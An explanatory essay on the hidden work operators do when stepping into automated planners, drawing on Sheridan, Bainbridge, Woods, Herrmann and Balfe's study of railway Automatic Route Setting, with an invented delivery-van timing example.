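# The hidden work of intervening in automated planning, and why operators struggle to do it

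## What does it take to step into an automated plan?

Automated planning is the use of software to choose and order future actions under constraints such as deadlines, capacities and safety rules. Delivery firms use automated planners to assign parcels to vans. Railways use them to set routes through junctions, airlines to plan flights, and data centres to decide which machine runs which program. Many of these systems plan continuously in a cycle called the planning loop. The software reads data about the current situation, makes or revises a plan, sends it out for execution and starts again.

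An operator or supervisor usually remains answerable for the outcome of an automated plan, and has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. An intervention can mean stopping the software, editing one step, adding a rule or taking over the whole job. Most interventions look trivial to an onlooker, who sees only a click, a drag across the screen or a typed command. Since the early 1980s, researchers who study people and machines at work have argued that this visible act is a small part of the job. The operator first has to find out what the plan is doing and why, and afterwards has to deal with whatever the change disturbed and keep the software from reversing it. According to these researchers, designers and managers tend to overlook this hidden work, as do many operators until they have to do it.

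Planners are usually installed for their speed, which also makes it harder for operators to step in. *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2014) calls automated planners critical for small teams that supervise many machines, because the software is faster than people at finding paths and allocating resources when conditions keep changing. An operator who steps in therefore works more slowly than the software that rebuilds the plan.

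### The supervisor's job

Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the moment-to-moment control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an operator who interacts with a computer intermittently, sending commands to some task through it and getting feedback in return. A driver parking by hand corrects the car several times a second, but a supervisor may leave the computer alone for an hour and then need to understand, at short notice, what it has been doing.

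The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* after a workshop of nine specialists. A manager gives general directions, and staff turn these into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager needs to deal with the details. The analogy is imperfect because a manager can ask an employee why a job went to one van rather than another, while many planning programs give operators no way to ask.

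Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired that workshop, divided the supervisor's job into five roles:

- Plan: decide what the computer should do, and set subgoals.
- Teach: give the computer its instructions.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make minor adjustments.
- Intervene: break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, to handle an emergency by hand, or to carry out maintenance or repair.
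- Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

Of these roles, monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. Intervening usually leads back to new instructions over a somewhat longer interval, and learning feeds into planning over a still longer one. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gave a slightly different list of six roles. The extra one, between monitoring and intervening, was discovering that the machine had failed or finished its task. The five-role version includes this in monitoring, which is unfortunate because much of the hidden work starts with that discovery.

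Some interventions are as simple as they look. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The operator can see the door and the passenger and knows why the door is closing, and nothing else in the building depends on it. If any of these conditions were missing, the operator would need to prepare before pressing the button.

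A second line of research, cognitive systems engineering, examined what that preparation involves. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, traces its principles to a 1983 paper by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, and to European studies of human-machine systems in the decade before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of the 1983 paper, contrasts their approach with older studies that dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of working with machines. The founders used the field's name to mean the engineering of cognitive systems, though Hollnagel notes, in a passage that appears in *engineering cognitive systems* (2017), that it could also mean systems engineering from a cognitive point of view.

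In *Cognitive Technologies* in 1985, Woods described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify its actions. People and some machines fit this description. A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine judged by their combined performance. A planner that produces good plans 99 times in 100 performs well by itself, but if nobody can correct the hundredth plan in time, the joint system has failed when the firm most needed its supervisor. Woods was already criticising designs that let users only accept or override the machine's solution.

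### One variable or a whole plan

People's idea of taking over from a machine comes largely from control loops such as cruise control, which compares the car's speed with a set speed and adjusts the engine according to the gap. A driver who dislikes the result presses a pedal. The driver has only one variable to control, can read its value on the dashboard, and sees the pedal's effect within a second or two. A driver who overdoes it can correct the mistake with the same pedal. Some control loops are much harder (an aircraft has several coupled variables), but the operator still acts, checks the result and corrects it.

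Stepping into an automated plan takes more than a single action, because changing one part affects others. On a delivery route, the van's arrival time at each stop is its arrival time at the previous stop, plus the time spent there, plus the drive between the two. A new stop that adds 12 minutes therefore makes every later stop 12 minutes later, except where the route has slack to absorb the delay. Each of those customers may have a delivery window, the driver has a limit on working hours, and the van has a weight limit. The parcel also has to come off another van, whose route then changes too. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured in 1984 that the wider the effects of a control action, and the longer it takes to act, the more likely a supervisor is to lose control through a wrong move. They offered no measurements, but the delivery example does show that a local change can have wide effects.

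Feedback also arrives late. A dispatcher who moves a stop at 10 a.m. may not learn until 2 p.m. that it was a mistake, and by then dragging the stop back won't fix it.

The planner keeps running after an operator edits the plan. Cruise control also returns a car to its set speed when the driver's foot comes off the pedal, but the driver knows what that speed is. When a planner recalculates from fresh data, it may put the moved stop back where it was, or keep the edit and rearrange everything around it, and the operator cannot always predict which. Unless the software treats the edit as a fixed constraint, the next run can discard it.

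In experiments with simulated unmanned vehicles, an operator supervises several vehicles while software proposes new schedules. The results suggest that the pace of this loop is itself a burden. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the planner's requests to consider a new plan, and imposed their own rapid replans, increased their workload and reduced what the vehicle network could do. The operators may have differed in other ways, since those with video game experience cooperated more with the automation and got better results. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that more frequent prompts to replan had led to higher workload and lower performance in an earlier experiment, and that most operators changed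 the rate once the researchers let them.

### Ways of intervening

An operator can step in in several ways, which require very different amounts of thought. The bluntest is to stop the planner. A van dispatcher, for example, can also override one action ("do not send van 4 to the depot"), add a constraint ("nothing to the harbour after three"), or edit the plan by moving a stop. The dispatcher can also change the planner's goal, say from lowest fuel use to fewest late deliveries, or correct its input data, such as a wrong address. Finally, the dispatcher can take over and route the vans by hand.

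In a preprint posted in July 2026, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) ranks interventions by how much planning they demand of the person. The order differs from a ranking by how much control the person takes, which would make a full takeover the most demanding. Herrmann's ranking has six levels and is applied both to continuous processes, such as driving, and to separate decisions, such as warehouse orders.

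| Level | What the operator does | Continuous process | Separate decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pauses the automation or rejects a decision, then lets it resume | Holds automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Delays one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or changes one decision | Drives by hand past a construction site | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
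| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Slows the car in a scenic landscape | Takes certain goods off priority handling |
| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | Raises the threshold for an alarm on a heating system | Makes a route planner avoid one road, to see whether rush-hour trips get faster |
| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period or future cases | Cuts back the watering for some days | Holds one type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
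| 6 | Acts on several linked processes and allows for side effects | Delays several household appliances until the sun is back | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

Herrmann places taking over at only level 2 of the scale because detailed control can draw on existing habits, some of them unconscious, as when a practised driver takes the wheel. To change a threshold, a person has to anticipate what the new value will do, and if the change is for next week, they have to do this without prompt feedback. At the top of the scale, they have to think about several processes that affect one another.

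The ranking fits planning loops well, but an intervention's level can be hard to recognise. Moving one stop between two vans looks like level 2, the change of a single decision, but it is really level 6 because the two routes depend on each other and on the promises made to other customers. The screen doesn't show this difference. The table also ranks takeover low, which assumes that the person has a practised routine to fall back on. A driver has such a routine, but a dispatcher who takes over forty routes that software has always drawn up probably doesn't, so a full takeover belongs much higher in the ranking for automated planning.

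Herrmann derived the taxonomy's levels by reasoning from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan, act and use feedback, and did not test whether people find level 5 harder than level 3. Herrmann also uses "intervention" more narrowly than usual, to mean only a temporary change after which the automation resumes. In these terms, a permanent change is a reconfiguration, and an emergency stop that shuts the system down is neither.

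### The work in order

The work of intervening tends to follow the sequence below, whatever the kind of intervention. Operators skip steps and double back, but the task requires roughly this order.

The operator has to notice that something is wrong. This is hard because a bad plan often looks like a good one until someone carries it out, and because a supervisor of many processes cannot watch any of them closely. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested operators who supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles using only high-level commands. The operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow, also dropped significantly.

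Next, the operator has to find out where the vans are, what they have already delivered, and which instructions have gone out. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that in a layered system, what happens at one level tends to be hidden from the others. That separation is efficient on a normal day, but it makes the state of the whole system very hard to assess when something breaks. Operators may also have very little time. In automatic mode, the American Patriot air defence system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Cummings and colleagues judge this too short to sort out false targets, which Patriot radars sometimes displayed when other batteries were close by, or to establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within eleven days in the spring of 2003. The short window is only part of the explanation,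 because poor training and unclear procedures also contributed.

The operator then needs to know the data, constraints and costs that led the planner to this plan rather than another. Without them, the operator cannot tell a mistake from a sound choice made for reasons they cannot see. According to a diagram in Sheridan and Hennessy's report, the human will mistake the computer's actions for errors when it uses options the human does not know about and gives no explanation. Herrmann gives the example of a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could simply grab the wheel, but Herrmann argues that the driver should still know whether the sensors cannot detect such ground, the software misreads the data, or a camera is dirty, because each calls for a different remedy.

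The reason for intervening often determines the point of entry, the place in the system where a change will do the most good and the least damage. In the parking case, the driver has at least four such places. She can take over entirely, stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the software to turn at a greater distance, or keep automatic steering and trigger each change of direction herself. All four save the tree, but they differ in how long she has to stay involved and what else they affect.

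Making the change is the visible act, and usually the quickest part.

Repairing the knock-on effects can take much longer. The same diagram in Sheridan and Hennessy's report predicts that a manual override will have unforeseen effects wherever the computer has no information about part of the system and the human knows it imperfectly. In a chain of automated steps, some effects may already be under way. Herrmann describes a warehouse system that determines when to reorder an item, after which another system picks the supplier and schedules the transport. The quantity is easy to correct before that second step, but correcting it afterwards also means contacting the supplier and rearranging the transport.

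The operator then has to keep the planner from undoing the change, by locking the edited step or turning it into a constraint on the next run. This is in tension with Herrmann's design advice that interventions should lapse by themselves. Herrmann has a good reason for that advice. Some truck drivers switch off the emergency brake assistant where cars cut in from a slip road, and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would remove that risk. An edit to a plan, however, has to last until somebody has carried it out, which may be hours later. The override for a moved delivery should therefore expire when the customer has the parcel, not after a set number of minutes.

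Operators who change a plan also have to tell other people. Other staff may still be following the old plan, or may mistake the change for an error and undo it. Herrmann notes that an intervention brings risks when others cannot tell whether it is still active. If the owner of a smart home overrides an alarm, for instance, the security firm needs to be able to verify that an occupant did it. Operators also need support, since many employees will reject a machine's result only if their organisation backs them.

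Finally, the operator hands control back, which means removing temporary locks, restoring settings and checking that the automation has resumed from the actual current state. The forgotten brake assistant is an example of failure at this step.

Designers can make several of these steps easier by showing what the automation is doing and why (observability) and by giving operators simple ways to redirect it without taking over everything (directability). How much this helps is an empirical question, as is whether the effort these steps require, rather than loss of skill or attention, keeps operators from stepping in.

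### One stop, two vans

In this invented example, a dispatcher supervises two delivery vans. The planner recalculates both routes every 300 seconds and can overwrite any manual edit unless someone has locked it. A customer on van A's route phones to say the loading bay closes early today. Van A will arrive too late, but van B passes nearby in time, so the dispatcher decides to move the stop to van B. The planner has just finished a run when the dispatcher starts making the change.

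| Task | Time taken | Clock when finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find out why the planner chose van A | 60 s | 60 s |
| Check van B's load, hours and delivery windows | 90 s | 150 s |
| Drag the stop from van A to van B | 5 s | 155 s |
| Repair a delivery window that the move has broken | 120 s | 275 s |
| Lock the change | 30 s | 305 s |
| Tell the driver | 60 s | 365 s |

The drag takes 5 of the 365 seconds, or about 1.4 per cent. A colleague watching the dispatcher would call it a five-second job, and the screen's designer might too. The whole job takes even longer than 365 seconds, because the table leaves out noticing the problem and removing the lock once van B has made the delivery.

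The order of events does more harm than the total time. The planner runs again at 300 seconds, with no record of the phone call and the lock still five seconds from completion, so it overwrites the edit and returns the stop to van A. If the dispatcher does not notice, the lock then keeps the wrong plan in place, and the driver of van B spends the next minute hearing about a stop that is no longer on that van's route.

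A dispatcher cannot avoid a planner run by choosing when to start, because the work from start to lock takes 305 seconds and the planner runs every 300. The edit is unprotected for 150 seconds, from the end of the drag to the end of the locking. That is half the planner's cycle, so a dispatcher who starts at a random moment will lose the edit half the time. In the other half, the planner runs before the drag is finished, and the reasons and constraints the dispatcher has been checking may be out of date.

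An experienced dispatcher might lock the stop straight after dragging it and repair the broken window later. That shortens the unprotected period to 30 seconds and cuts the chance of losing the edit to one in ten, but it leaves a faulty route live for two minutes. Entering the new closing time as data and letting the next run replan both vans would be better still, because it needs no lock and perhaps no repair. However, the system must have a field for closing times, and the dispatcher must be willing to accept whatever else the planner rearranges. If the firm shortened the cycle to 60 seconds to get fresher routes, the drag would still take five seconds, but even a dispatcher who locks first would lose the edit half the time.

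## What did the first cognitive systems engineers say about taking over from a machine?

The early argument about taking over from machines came largely from the process industries, where computers had begun to run plants making products such as chemicals and steel. An operator sat in the control room in case the computer could not handle a situation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this job was harder than it looked. Her paper does not mention cognitive systems engineering, but it deals with the same question of what a person needs to work with a machine.

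Bainbridge's "ironies" begin with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient, and so tries to remove them by automating as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. One of these is "take-over", which Bainbridge presents as a paradox because automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. She and Woods, who took up the subject two years later, both described effort that has to come before the visible act, though neither used the phrase "hidden work".

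### A feel for the process

Bainbridge wrote that operators of manually controlled plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. They could read the instruments in a minute or two. They spend the rest of the time building up what she called "working storage", which consists of predictions and decisions about the process rather than raw readings.

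Suppose a tank is at 80 degrees. The operator who has been controlling it knows that the temperature will climb for another ten minutes because she opened a valve earlier, and that she will need to close a second valve before it reaches 90. A colleague who has just walked in and read the dial knows only the current temperature.

An operator who has been watching a computer control the tank is in much the same position as the newcomer. Bainbridge argued that anyone who has to act quickly in this position can do so only on minimum information. Decisions that draw on a wide knowledge of the plant have to wait until the operator has had time to check and think. The dispatcher with two vans had to catch up in this way before she could move the stop. If she had drawn up both routes by hand that morning, she would already have known most of the facts.

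Bainbridge gives no source or figures for the observation that manual operators arrive early at a change of shift. From it, she inferred that operators taking over from a computer also need time to understand what the process is doing. The inference is persuasive because a shift change is the easier case. The new operator knows when it will happen, the process is usually running normally, and the previous operator is still there to answer questions. An operator who takes over from a computer often does so because something has gone wrong. Not every takeover requires half an hour of preparation, though, since someone who only needs to close one valve can do it without understanding the state of the whole plant.

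Bainbridge had firmer evidence on manual skill. In several studies, experienced operators moved a process smoothly and quickly to a new steady level with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, Bainbridge argued, an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. When the process starts to swing, this operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong, and every further correction adds to the workload.

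Bainbridge made a similar argument about knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop this kind only by trying things and seeing the results. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and she reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that the next generation of operators would not have.

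Skill and working storage need different remedies. Operators keep up a skill through regular practice, so Bainbridge suggested giving them a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that was impossible, time on a simulator. But however much they practice, operators who have been out of touch for two hours still have to catch up on what the plant is doing.

How much the delay matters depends on how long the process can safely run without intervention. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended that the system shut itself down. If the plant can run on for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. An operator cannot usefully respond to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as can happen in a pressurised water reactor, even after being in control all along. Bainbridge thought such processes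 needed a reliable automatic response whatever it cost, and that if engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can sometimes buy time with responses they have rehearsed until they are automatic. A dispatcher using a delivery planner has minutes rather than seconds to respond, but shutting the planner down is disruptive because it leaves forty vans stationary.

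### Checking a faster computer

Bainbridge also doubted that an operator could tell when to take over, and called monitoring the computer's decisions "an impossible task". If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately. She argued that an operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet firms often install the computer because they consider human judgement inadequate for the task, so it is unclear whose decision should stand when the operator disagrees with the computer's.

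Bainbridge did not test this argument with an experiment, and it is too strong for many plans, because checking a plan can be much easier than making one. A van can visit ten stops in 3,628,800 orders. No dispatcher can confirm that the planner's order is the best, but she can see in a minute or so whether it meets all ten delivery windows. She may also know something missing from the planner's data, such as a loading bay that closes early, in which case she doesn't need to check its arithmetic. The argument holds best when the operator suspects that a valid plan is a poor one.

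She concluded that if operators have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that people can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its decisions to see how far they agree with it.

Tracing back is useful because a disagreement often starts at a single point. Suppose a planner sends a parcel the long way round because its records wrongly show van B as full. A dispatcher who can follow the steps will agree with everything except that record, and she can correct it and leave the rest alone. Without the steps, she has only the finished route and her objection to it. Tracing back is harder still with many route planners, because they search through large numbers of candidate routes and keep the best-scoring one,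 which leaves no short chain of reasons to follow.

Noticing a fault is itself difficult. Psychologists had found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Some employers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller keeps the level normal by opening the inlet further, until the inlet is fully open and the level suddenly falls. A route planner can similarly hide that a van keeps running late by moving its stops to other vans until none of them has any slack left. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also watch for unusual movements in what they control.

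Bainbridge had some evidence that checking a computer takes effort. In a study A. R. Ephrath reported in 1980, operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Her only reference for this is a verbal presentation. In a 1981 experiment by Ephrath and L. R. Young, people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, but an autopilot improved performance in a cockpit simulator, where there was much more to do.

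Bainbridge quotes a 1972 finding by H. W. Sinaiko that does not fit easily with the idea that effort deters intervention. People seemed willing to let a computer assign most of the tasks when loads were light, but they overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, although they presumably had less attention to spare.

Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She used this example to show how much skill matters to people, partly because a skilled operator knows he can take over if he has to. It also fits her point about working storage, since operators who run the plant themselves don't have to work out what state it is in before they act. She does not report the operators' own reasons for switching to manual.

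### The machine expert and its human filter

In 1985 Woods, then at the Westinghouse Research and Development Center, applied similar reasoning to expert systems, which were programs that used knowledge collected from specialists to solve problems such as medical diagnosis. His article examines a hypothetical "computer consultant" whose designers have focused on building a machine expert that usually gets the answer right.

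The user starts a session, and the program determines what data it needs and prompts the user for them. It then gives a solution and, if it can, a justification. The user accepts the solution or overrides it. Designers typically leave the user to collect the data and carry out the decision. Woods concluded that they were using the person as an interface between the machine and its environment, rather than designing an interface between the user and the machine. He called the user's two remaining roles "data gatherer" and "solution filter".

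When users rejected a program's answers, its developers tended to see this as a shortcoming in the users and called it a problem of "user acceptance". Woods quotes a 1983 proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. He thought rejection was very often a symptom of poor "cognitive coupling" between person and machine, for example when the machine controlled the whole exchange.

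Filtering is also harder than simply choosing to "accept" or "override". An expert system often returned several possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each, and the user had to decide what the machine's solution was. The most likely diagnosis is not always the one to act on, because a less likely fault may do far more damage. The likelihoods could also mislead, because many programs calculated them by non-standard methods that justified only a ranking, but displayed them as if the differences between them were meaningful. A user who saw 0.8 beside one fault and 0.4 beside another might think the first was twice as likely, when the figures showed only that it was more likely.

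A person can filter a machine's solution by solving the problem independently and comparing the answers, but then the person does the whole job and gets little help from the machine. Woods objected that this arrangement is redundant when it could be diverse, because the person and the machine do the same work even though each may know things the other does not.

An explanation from the program would help, but Woods had seen commercial developers worry about providing one. If it listed the rules that had led to a solution, a competitor who collected enough of these lists might be able to build a comparable product. Some developers of diagnostic systems also feared that good explanations would make users skilled enough to leave and set up in competition.

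These remarks about developers come from first-hand observation. The consultant is a model case. Woods left readers to judge how typical it was, but added that people had built expert systems this way. He also said that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, and suggested modelling this task as signal detection.

### Five unfinished wires

Woods's article describes the difficulty of intervening most concretely in a quotation from A. Finegold, who wrote in 1984 about programs that design integrated circuits (chips). Such a program places the parts of a circuit and connects them with wires. Finegold complained that the machine tended to dominate the human, so that an experienced designer had to either let it do all the work or do it all himself. If he chose the machine, it kept him out of the job and might then stop with five wires undone,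 leaving him to fix them. He did not know why the program had placed things as it had, or why it could not handle the remaining wires, so, in Finegold's words, "He must rethink the entire problem from the beginning".

In a circuit with 1,000 connections, a program that left five wires unconnected would have completed 99.5 per cent of the job. Finegold does not explain the geometry, but wires on the same layer of a chip cannot cross without touching, so the other 995 may well have left no room for the last five. To make room, the engineer has to move something. A part may be where it is because a signal has to arrive quickly, because two wires would interfere if they ran side by side, or for no particular reason. An engineer who had laid out the circuit himself would remember which placements mattered, but one who takes over from the program has to work that out for each part he wants to move.

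Finegold was reporting a general complaint, and the passage identifies no specific program or circuit and gives no working time. "The entire problem" may also be an exaggeration, since an engineer could perhaps fit two or three of the wires by trial and error. The example is still useful because it separates the difficulty of not knowing the reasons from other difficulties. The engineer can see exactly what is missing, and the circuit doesn't change while he thinks. The van dispatcher had neither advantage, because her planner's route looked complete and the next run could discard her edit. Neither Bainbridge nor Woods dealt with software that later reverses an operator's correction.

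### Responsibility without authority

Finegold's engineer had to do everything or nothing, and Woods saw a similar problem for anyone who has to answer for a machine's advice. The user of the computer consultant has the authority to override it in principle, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers, and is responsible for the outcome either way. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind" and expected people to escape it in one of two ways. Some would always reject the machine's output, perhaps by finding or creating grounds to call it unreliable. Others would give up their responsibility and never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

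He contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist. People generally give the specialist both authority and responsibility for the case. The computer consultant takes over the problem solving, but its user remains responsible.

Woods cited earlier reports of the double bind. One came from work with decision aids that did not use AI, and another from a 1976 evaluation of a steel rolling mill whose automation had turned operators into supervisors without providing for the new role. He extended these observations to expert systems by argument.

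Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, later spelled out how the trap looks after something has gone wrong. Calling the machine's output "advice" does not help, because people who know the outcome can fault the operator in each of these cases:

| What the operator did | What turned out to be true | The criticism afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the machine's solution | It was right | The operator should have followed it |
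| Followed the machine's solution | It was wrong | The operator should have seen the error |
| Doubted the machine's solution | It was wrong, but the operator's own remedy failed too | The operator should have handled it better |

The last case connects the double bind with the effort of intervening. To reject a plan safely, an operator needs a better one and has to make it from what is known at that moment. A supervisor who has the right to override a plan but lacks the time or information to make another has little real authority.

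Written procedures can create the same bind without any computer. Woods and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear power plant that made its staff follow all written procedures word for word. Regulators had encouraged detailed procedures after the Three Mile Island accident. The procedures were inevitably incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and situations arose that their writers had not foreseen. Staff were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, even a bad one, or if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. The official process for requesting changes was slow and cumbersome.

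The staff responded by developing a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". This system consisted of unofficial practices that got round the rules, so it differs from "hidden work" despite the similar name. Hirschhorn's study is good evidence that people in a double bind find ways to cope, and that the official account of the job may leave those ways out.

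### When technicians used a machine expert

*Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied the question with technicians who were troubleshooting with an expert system, instead of with the hypothetical consultant. The program controlled the diagnosis by asking the technician questions, and it relied on the answers for its data. It could solve the problem by itself only if those data were correct.

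In a later summary, Woods and colleagues reported that this way of working together was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". It had trouble with novel situations, special conditions, mistakes in carrying out the program's instructions, and bugs in the program itself. In each case, somebody has to notice that the diagnosis has gone off course and correct it.

A passive user, who answers the questions and carries out the instructions, cannot do that. An active user has to keep up a separate diagnosis, use it to judge whether the program's next request makes sense, and recover when it does not. The question-and-answer format has no place for this thinking, so users have to do it alongside the dialogue. The summary supports the claim that the arrangement breaks down under complications, but it gives no success rates for the two kinds of user, so we can't estimate from it how often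 this happens or how much an active user gains.

Studies of nuclear plant operators during simulated and actual accidents found similar failures with paper instructions. Some operators kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed and called for something else. Others saw correctly that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. The second kind of failure is more worrying for anyone who intervenes in a plan, because these operators were right to depart from the instructions and still failed.

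An experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984) suggests that explanations might have helped. People assembling an electrical circuit made fewer errors when their list of steps came with an explanation of how the steps related to the device's structure and function. This is some of the most direct early evidence that people work better from a plan when they know the reasons for it, though assembling a circuit is simpler than repairing somebody else's plan.

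The same trouble also arises between people. Woods drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped university computer users face to face. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific information, thought it over and gave a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

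Woods drew on such studies to list questions that a good adviser should be able to answer, including what would happen if the user took a certain action, whether it would have side effects, what has to be in place first, and what consequences will need handling afterwards. A dispatcher who wants to move a stop needs the same answers.

Woods argued that a well-designed partnership could do more than reduce breakdowns. People and machines have partial and overlapping expertise, he wrote, and together they could do better than either alone. With a poor design, he warned, the pair might do worse than the machine by itself. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, traces today's research on "joint activity" to this argument but finds few measured examples of the gain. One is a 2019 study in which chemists and a machine tried to identify compounds with certain properties.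 The chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time, the machine about 72 per cent, and the two together about 76 per cent. The chemists used their intuition to guide the machine's data gathering, so they contributed before the machine reached its answer, whereas a person acting as Woods's solution filter has to wait until afterwards.

### Fault management at NASA

By 1991 the argument had moved on to systems in a working organisation. In *Making intelligent systems team players* (1991), Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, including Woods and Johannesen, evaluated NASA's intelligent fault-management systems, which help people deal with equipment failures as they happen. The first results of this multi-year project were a description of real-time fault management in aerospace, recommendations with examples, a list of open research issues, and advice on making human interaction part of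 system design. These results are guidance drawn from case studies, and do not measure how much work it takes an operator to redirect such a system or take over from it.

The project changed how its researchers described the user. In *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) treat the person as one of the subsystems that together carry out the task. Designers then have to specify what information and activities the human and the software need in order to coordinate, as they would for two pieces of equipment. Christoffersen and Woods later reduced the idea of a "team player" to two properties, observability and directability.

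The 1992 paper also separates the requirements for this interaction from those for the user interface (the displays and controls). Suppose a program has decided to shut off a pump and the operator wants to keep it running. The button that cancels the shutdown is part of the user interface. For the interaction, the operator must also know which of the program's later steps assume the pump is off, and the program must have a record of how long the operator's decision applies. If the design specifies only the button, the operator has to sort out both while the fault is still developing.

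## What happens when railway signallers try to correct automatic route setting?

British signallers had worked with an automated planner for about twenty years when Nora Balfe, a human factors researcher, studied how they corrected it. Signallers set the points, the movable rails that direct trains at junctions, and give trains permission to move. The planner, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), does most of this from the timetable, and the signaller steps in when it is about to send the wrong train first. Balfe's *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010) describes ARS as it was that year, when 11 signalling centres used it.

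Balfe spent three years at the headquarters of Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and helped to fund the research, and made 89 visits to signal boxes. Much of her evidence comes from two sets of interviews. The first set is eight surviving videos, each about three hours long, that researchers from University College London filmed with signallers at work in London in 1999. For the second, Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two former ones. Most of them liked ARS, with reservations, and only one preferred to work without it.

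ARS mistakes cause delays rather than endangering lives, because a separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, whether ARS or a person tries to set it. Signallers trusted the interlocking completely, so when they corrected ARS they were usually trying to prevent a delay.

### How ARS chose a route

Each day ARS downloaded the timetable for its area. When a train arrived, ARS read its identity code, looked up its path and listed the stretches of track the train would need. It then checked this list against those of other nearby trains. Two trains could conflict by needing the same track, in the same or opposite directions, or by needing lines that cross.

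Every ten seconds, ARS checked whether any train needed more route, aiming to keep two green signals ahead of each one. If trains were competing for the track, ARS calculated a "weighted delay" for each possible order from the trains' priority, current lateness and expected progress. A train got its route only if the comparison favoured it over every competitor and the track was free. Otherwise it waited, and ARS repeated the comparison ten seconds later.

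Suppose an express and a freight train approach the same junction. (The numbers here are invented, and the real calculation used more factors.) The express would lose three minutes by waiting and the freight train four, but each minute of delay to the express counts double. Sending the freight train first therefore gives a weighted delay of 6 and sending the express first gives 4, so the express goes first. Then the express stops at a station for longer than planned, and would now lose only one minute by waiting. The weighted delays become 2 and 4, so the freight train goes first.

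A signaller who queried ARS before and after that station stop would get two different answers, each correct at the time. Signallers could ask about any train, but the reply, shown on a side screen, described only the latest comparison. Balfe concluded that ARS could not show what it was going to do, because it made each decision only as it carried it out. "It won't necessarily tell you the truth," one signaller said of the replies. Another trusted replies that ARS was holding a train until a certain time, but not replies that it was giving priority to another train, which was sensible because ARS kept recalculating priorities.

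Finegold's circuit engineer could at least study a finished layout, but signallers had to predict what ARS would choose without seeing the weights it used. The weights also differed between workstations, because engineers programmed ARS separately for each one. The signallers' nine-week training course did not cover ARS, so they learned about it from colleagues and by using it. One signaller said it still constantly surprised him after 17 years.

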